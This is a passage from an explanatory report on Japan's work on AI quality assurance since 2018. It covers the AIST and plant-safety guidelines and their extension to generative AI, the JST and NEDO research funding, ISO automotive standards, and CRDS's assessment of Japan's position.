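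The largest gap is in the list of conditions. It leaves out snow, so the tests don't measure how well the detector works in snow. Adding snow would create eight more cells and require another 24,000 tests, but the list would still leave out low sun, broken street lamps and people carrying large boxes. Oiwa's 2018 list ranged from the state of the tyres to whether the driver was asleep. Developers can add to such a list by studying accidents and near misses, but they cannot calculate how many conditions they have missed.

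### Oil and chemical plants

Both guidelines are general, so CRDS expected industries to need their own versions and collections of examples. It pointed to one for oil and chemical plants, which three government bodies responsible for industry, fire safety and labour issued in November 2020, five months after the first AIST guideline. The second edition, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), gives ageing plants and a shortage of safety staff as the reasons for using AI in such dangerous places.

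Like AIST, the three bodies organised their method around three qualities. They applied it to five uses of AI in plants and provided forms for operators to record each assessment. According to the labour ministry's summary of the revision, operators had increasingly adopted the guideline since its publication, and the new edition reflected their experience. It explained the forms in more detail and answered common questions. It also included seven practical examples, covering all five uses, with completed assessments and forms.

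The revision also clarified how the assessment fits with methods that plants already use. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks what would happen if, for example, a flow or temperature departed from its intended value. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part could fail and the consequences. Suppose an operator uses AI to estimate how thin a pipe has become. A HAZOP can show what would happen if the pipe burst, which helps the operator decide how accurate the estimate must be. The operator can then use the AI assessment to check whether the training data include pipes of the same material and age.

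The seven examples are good evidence that operators can complete the procedure for real uses of AI. They do not show whether plants that follow it have fewer accidents, which would require a comparison with similar plants that do not follow it. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2021) sent the revised guideline to local fire authorities as advice, so plants did not have to adopt it.

### Extending the guidelines to generative AI

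Both organisations have continued to revise their guidelines. AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* page lists four Japanese editions, from June 2020, July 2021, August 2022 and December 2023, with English translations of the first three. By September 2025, AIST had also released revision 4.2 of the fourth edition, and QA4AI had issued an edition dated April 2025. A talk by the Japanese software company SmartHR, *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025) ("Exploring and learning about quality assurance for products with large language models"), links to both. This shows that at least some people testing such products consult the guidelines, but it is weak evidence that they follow them closely.

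Generative AI is hard to fit into the original AIST procedure. Testers can count a pedestrian detector's mistakes because it either finds a person or misses one. Summaries are harder to score, since two different summaries of the same report may both be good, and a third may be accurate but leave out a fact the reader needed. A company using another firm's language model may also know little about its training data, which makes the qualities in group B difficult to check. The fourth edition already contained a section on building with ready-made models.

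AIST published a separate *生成AI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025) ("Generative AI Quality Management Guideline") in May 2025. In March 2026 it added the *マルチモーダルAI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026) ("Multimodal AI Quality Management Guideline"), for AI that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"* page describes a project, led by Oiwa from April 2025 to March 2026, that combined guideline writing with research on evaluating AI safety.

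Companies still have to turn broad aims into tests. The AI Quality Management Initiative (AI 品質マネジメントイニシアティブ), in material from its 2025 working group, notes that criteria for language models are often vague. It cites the QA4AI guideline as one that includes ethics alongside accuracy, even though ethics is extremely hard to measure. It also discusses using a language model to judge the answers. This makes it practical to check thousands of them, but the judge also makes mistakes. If it detects only half the bad answers, then 3,000 answers with none flagged put the failure rate below about 0.2%, twice the figure for a perfect judge. The tester also needs people to check a sample of the judge's decisions to estimate how many bad answers it misses.

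### Are the guidelines enough for certification?

In 2023, CRDS asked whether the two guidelines were sufficient for practical development, certification by an independent body, and winning public acceptance. It hoped that people would improve them through use. The doubt about certification is the most serious, because a certifier has to decide whether a product passes, and two competent certifiers should normally reach the same decision.

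The AIST guideline leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Adopting it is voluntary, and AIST expects users to select the relevant parts and adapt them to their products. In the driving example, one assessor might accept the 24 cells while another insisted on including snow. They might also disagree about whether 0.1% was low enough. A general guideline can require the carmaker to analyse its conditions and justify its target, but it cannot list the right conditions or set the right target for every industry.

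AIST has never presented the guideline as a finished certification scheme. Its 2018 plan included later work on setting up a certification body, and in the fourth edition it describes the guideline as a possible technical starting point for one. The plant guideline shows how an industry can move closer to certification by choosing particular uses and recording assessments in a common format. A certifier would still need agreed pass marks and a rule for deciding when the list of conditions was complete enough. The certification services that CRDS saw emerging by 2026 were based on an international management standard and European law.

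The guidelines can be useful without a certifier, since a buyer and a developer only have to agree with each other. The AI Quality Management Initiative's *AI品質合意フレームワーク解説書* (2026) ("Guide to the AI Quality Agreement Framework") includes a sheet where they can write down their quality requirements. A carmaker and its supplier could use such a sheet to agree on the 24 conditions, the number of tests and who pays for retraining. A private contract cannot replace a public safety standard, however, because pedestrians have no part in the agreement.

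## What the state funded and what came of it

CRDS also gave officials five principles for designing a research programme:

1. Fund basic research that starts from a problem. The state names the problem, several teams try different solutions, and they combine the ones that work. CRDS thought Japan's existing programmes mostly pushed a promising technology towards the market or let researchers choose their own topics.
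2. Bring AI researchers and software engineers together. CRDS thought universities tended to undervalue programming skill, and companies had complained that academic software engineering was remote from their work.
3. Tie research and training to field trials and standards, with one body coordinating all three.
4. Start with automated driving, where international competition had already begun, and then carry the results to other industries.
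5. Move fast. CRDS believed Japan was slightly ahead of other countries, but warned against creating standards that only Japan would use.

### Where the money went

In 2018 Japan had a policy for improving AI technology and was preparing another that set out what society should expect from AI. CRDS argued that Japan also needed a policy for building systems that met those expectations. The government adopted seven social principles for AI in March 2019, including privacy, security and fairness. In June it adopted AI Strategy 2019, which made "Trusted Quality AI" a central research task.

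The education and science ministry then made "trusted AI" one of its strategic objectives for fiscal 2020. JST sets up research programmes to pursue these objectives, and it opened two for this one: CREST for teams and PRESTO for individual researchers. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a funder under the economy ministry, ran its own projects. In 2023 CRDS counted these as the main Japanese programmes:

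| Programme | Period | What it funded |
|---|---|---|
| JST ERATO, led by Hasuo | October 2016 to March 2025 | Mathematical methods for proving systems safe, mainly in automated driving |
| NEDO, AI reliability | Fiscal 2019 | 7 projects on explainable AI and 1 on AI quality |
| NEDO, AI that evolves with people | Fiscal 2020 to 2024 | 19 projects at the start, including 6 on explainable AI and 1 on evaluating and managing trustworthy AI |
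| JST Mirai, Engineerable AI, led by Ishikawa | April 2020 to March 2025 | Methods for building and repairing learned components, mainly for medicine and driving |
| JST CREST, trusted AI | October 2020 to March 2028 | 12 team projects, costing 3,729 million yen in total |
| JST PRESTO, trusted AI | From about the same time as CREST | Individual researchers |

The most direct practical results came from NEDO's funding, which supported AIST's work on its quality guideline and a test bed for machine-learning components.

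JST received 128 applications for CREST in three annual rounds and accepted 12, or 9%. Each team receives between 288 million and 387 million yen. Akiko Aizawa of NII, who supervises the programme, described its progress in a February 2025 report for the interim evaluation. Given that role, the report is better evidence of the teams' activities than of the quality of their work.

### Did the proposal bring about this funding?

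Some of the work began too early for the published proposal to have caused it. Hasuo's project had been running since 2016. Engineerable AI grew out of an exploratory project under Nobukazu Yoshioka that started in November 2018, a month before CRDS published the proposal. In September 2018, experts advising the government listed "AI engineering" in a draft national strategy. CRDS mentioned this in a footnote and took the term to include its own "AI software engineering".

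Another source of the phrase "Trusted Quality AI" is the business federation Keidanren, which used it in February 2019, four months before the government did. The proposal had presented AI quality as a possible Japanese strength, but without using that phrase. Keidanren may have drawn on the proposal, which CRDS had published two months earlier, though CRDS has not claimed this in its surveys.

In their accounts, neither JST nor CRDS says that the ministry cited the proposal when it set its objective. Aizawa traces the objective to growing concern about the reliability of AI systems and data, and links it to the government's social principles. In a February 2026 survey, CRDS wrote that a CREST project on fake media followed from a different CRDS proposal, published in March 2018. It made no such claim for the December 2018 proposal and only listed the projects that JST had run in the field.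 CRDS had good reason to mention a success, so the omission is some evidence against a direct link.

The best evidence that the proposal had some influence is that the same people were involved. CRDS's drafting team included staff from the JST departments responsible for Mirai and for strategic research. Akira Maeda, who headed the Mirai area that later funded Engineerable AI, spoke at CRDS's December 2017 workshop about themes for the next year's call. He may have picked up ideas there, but he may equally have arrived with the same concerns. CRDS had also interviewed Ishikawa and Hasuo, so the proposal partly reflected what the leaders of these projects already thought.

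JST suggested topics to CREST applicants that included explaining AI decisions, coping with unforeseen conditions, assuring the quality of whole systems, and combining deep learning with reasoning. These topics closely resemble the proposal's four research challenges. But the American agency DARPA was already funding research on explanation and safety assurance, so Japanese officials could have drawn up much the same list without CRDS.

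Without the proposal, Japan would probably still have had the ERATO and NEDO projects, the AIST guideline and a national commitment to trustworthy AI. CRDS may have had a smaller effect, helping JST staff see these problems as one field and write calls for research on them.

### Problem-driven research, and who did it

CREST only partly followed the idea of problem-driven research. The ministry set the goal, but so broadly that JST asked applicants to define "trusted AI" for themselves and say how they would measure it. The 12 teams work on different problems, including fake videos, surgical robots, music recommendations and online political debate, rather than competing to solve the same one.

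CRDS had also suggested stage gates, points at which a funder reviews projects and decides which to continue. JST did not use them in CREST because it wanted teams to have stable budgets, and asked for clear milestones instead. Engineerable AI came closer to CRDS's suggestion, since JST funded nine months of exploratory work before the full project.

Some CREST teams did produce methods that could help with quality assurance. Ichiro Takeuchi's team at Nagoya University studies how to test whether a region highlighted in a model's heat map, such as a patch of a brain scan, really differs from the rest of the image or only looks different because of noise. An ordinary statistical test exaggerates the evidence because the model selected the region for looking unusual in the same data. The team uses selective inference, which calculates how surprising the difference is given that the model selected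 that region. This can show that a highlighted pattern is unlikely to be noise, but not that the diagnosis is right.

Mahito Sugiyama's team at NII works on combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning. The team added logical constraints to an object detector of the kind used in automated driving, and won first and third place in a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. A constraint might be that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once.

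The programme moved further from software engineering as it went on. Only one of its 12 advisers specialised in software. In 2023 the advisers pointed out that the teams had different ideas of what trusted AI meant. When JST brought the teams together to discuss this, they talked past each other, because some considered only how well the AI performed and left out the people who had to trust it. Fukushima, who had led the work on the CRDS proposal, gave seminars on trust that helped them clarify the concepts. Aizawa reported that teams which had aimed only at quality assurance were beginning to put trustworthiness at the centre of their work. That goal may well be more useful to society, but CRDS had not proposed it.

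Aizawa judged that the research was going well, although progress varied between fields. The report also acknowledged that the technical basis for trusted AI was still uncertain and that Japan did not lead the world in AI.

Engineerable AI did more to join the two fields, since Ishikawa is a software engineering researcher. But one project could not create a large research community. In 2023 CRDS found that the basic research depended on a small number of leading researchers, with few others working on it. By 2026 it saw some improvement, including cooperation between Japan's AI Safety Institute and LLM-jp, a language model project centred on NII.

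### Starting with cars

The ERATO project and Engineerable AI both worked on automated driving, as CRDS had recommended. Hasuo's team extended the driving rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car can obey the original rules by staying in its lane, even when it needs to cross to the hard shoulder and stop. With the team's version, Goal-Aware RSS, engineers can prove that the car will stay safe and reach its goal.

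International standards for cars have also developed. ISO 26262, the established safety standard, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. A learned component can miss a pedestrian when nothing is broken, so the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published further documents:

- **ISO 21448 (2022)** asks developers to look for dangerous situations they had not foreseen, make them safe, and repeat the search.
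- **ISO/PAS 8800 (2024)** covers the weaknesses of AI components and the quality of their data.
- **ISO/TS 5083 (2025)** covers the design and checking of whole automated driving systems.

The two newest documents together cover both the learned component and the system around it, as CRDS had wanted. But ISO/TS 5083 grew out of a 2019 white paper by 11 non-Japanese companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu. ISO adopted most of the paper in a technical report in 2020 and later developed that report into the new specification. Japanese experts may have contributed to the later work.

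Other industries also went ahead without waiting for results from cars. Japan's oil and chemical plants had their own guideline in November 2020, four years before ISO published its specification on AI in cars.

### Standards without a coordinator

Japan has had more success in general AI standards. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI called SC 42, which CRDS describes as the most comprehensive body in the field. Japan leads 17 of its 67 projects. The committee has also drawn on the AIST guideline, so publicly funded research did feed into international standards, as CRDS had hoped. The proposal probably contributed little to this, because the committee dates from 2017 and AIST had planned its guideline before CRDS published it.

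Companies are also beginning to offer certification. One kind checks whether an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A carmaker could obtain this certificate by showing sound procedures for finding and handling faults, but the certificate would not show how often its pedestrian detector fails. The other kind will check whether products meet the European Union's AI Act, and European standards bodies are still working on the details. Japan's own AI law, passed in May 2025, contains no penalties. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes advice and software for evaluating AI.

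The government did not create the coordinating body that CRDS wanted, and in 2023 CRDS was still asking for one to connect research, field trials and standards. It also wanted the state to set quality and safety standards and to establish a certification body that would maintain suitable test data. Its 2018 request for rules on who owns a trained model was also unresolved. One difficulty is that a company can train a new model to imitate an existing one without copying it, and CRDS thought legal rules were still needed on how far to protect the original.

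### Did Japan keep its lead?

The first CREST projects began almost two years after the proposal. JST chose the last three teams in fiscal 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared and changed the field. Several teams then revised their plans, for example to study how large language models work internally.

CRDS's surveys give a rough idea of Japan's position. They grade each country's research on a four-step scale, from nothing notable to especially notable:

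| Country or region | Basic research, 2023 | Applied research, 2023 | Basic research, 2026 | Applied research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Notable | Notable | Especially notable | Little notable |
| United States | Notable | Notable | Especially notable | Especially notable |
| Europe | Notable | Notable | Notable | Notable |
| China | Notable | Notable | Especially notable | Especially notable |
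| South Korea | Nothing notable | Nothing notable | Little notable | Notable |

In 2018 CRDS thought Japan was slightly ahead. By 2023 it rated Japan level with the United States, Europe and China, though the rating scale was coarse and could hide a small lead.

The 2026 grades are not directly comparable, because CRDS had moved the subject into a wider field called "AI risk countermeasures", which also includes fake media, security and false statements by language models. Japan's high grade for basic research reflects its early quality guidelines, its work on standards and its research on fakes. CRDS attributed the low applied grade to Japanese companies' slow adoption of generative AI and to Japan's large models being behind those of the United States and China, so the grade is not evidence that Japanese companies are bad at assuring quality. CRDS made these judgements itself, and it is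 part of the agency that funded much of the research.

### Generative AI changes the task

CRDS wrote in February 2026 that AI software engineering was not yet an established field, although companies were already practising it. In 2018 it had expected building the discipline to take ten years, so the work was not yet late. But the way people make software had changed again. CRDS had described three methods: designing circuits, writing programs and giving examples. It now added a fourth, in which people tell a generative model in ordinary language what they want.

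A company that builds a language model into its product has to assure a component that may answer the same question differently each time. If it instead uses a model to write an ordinary program, engineers can read and test the finished code with established methods, but the person who asked for the program may not know how to check it. CRDS was particularly concerned about "vibe coding", in which people build software by talking to an AI that writes the code for them.

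CRDS wanted tests for single AI agents and research on how to stop a failure from spreading when many agents interact, perhaps with something like an electrical circuit breaker. It also discussed using AI to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In one proposed method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes.

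CRDS again asked for more basic research, because people tended to see quality and risk as practical matters for industry. It also raised a problem that was not in the 2018 proposal. Senior engineers can check an AI's designs because they have spent years writing software. If AI does most of that work, younger engineers may never get the practice they need to take over, so CRDS called for a training strategy.
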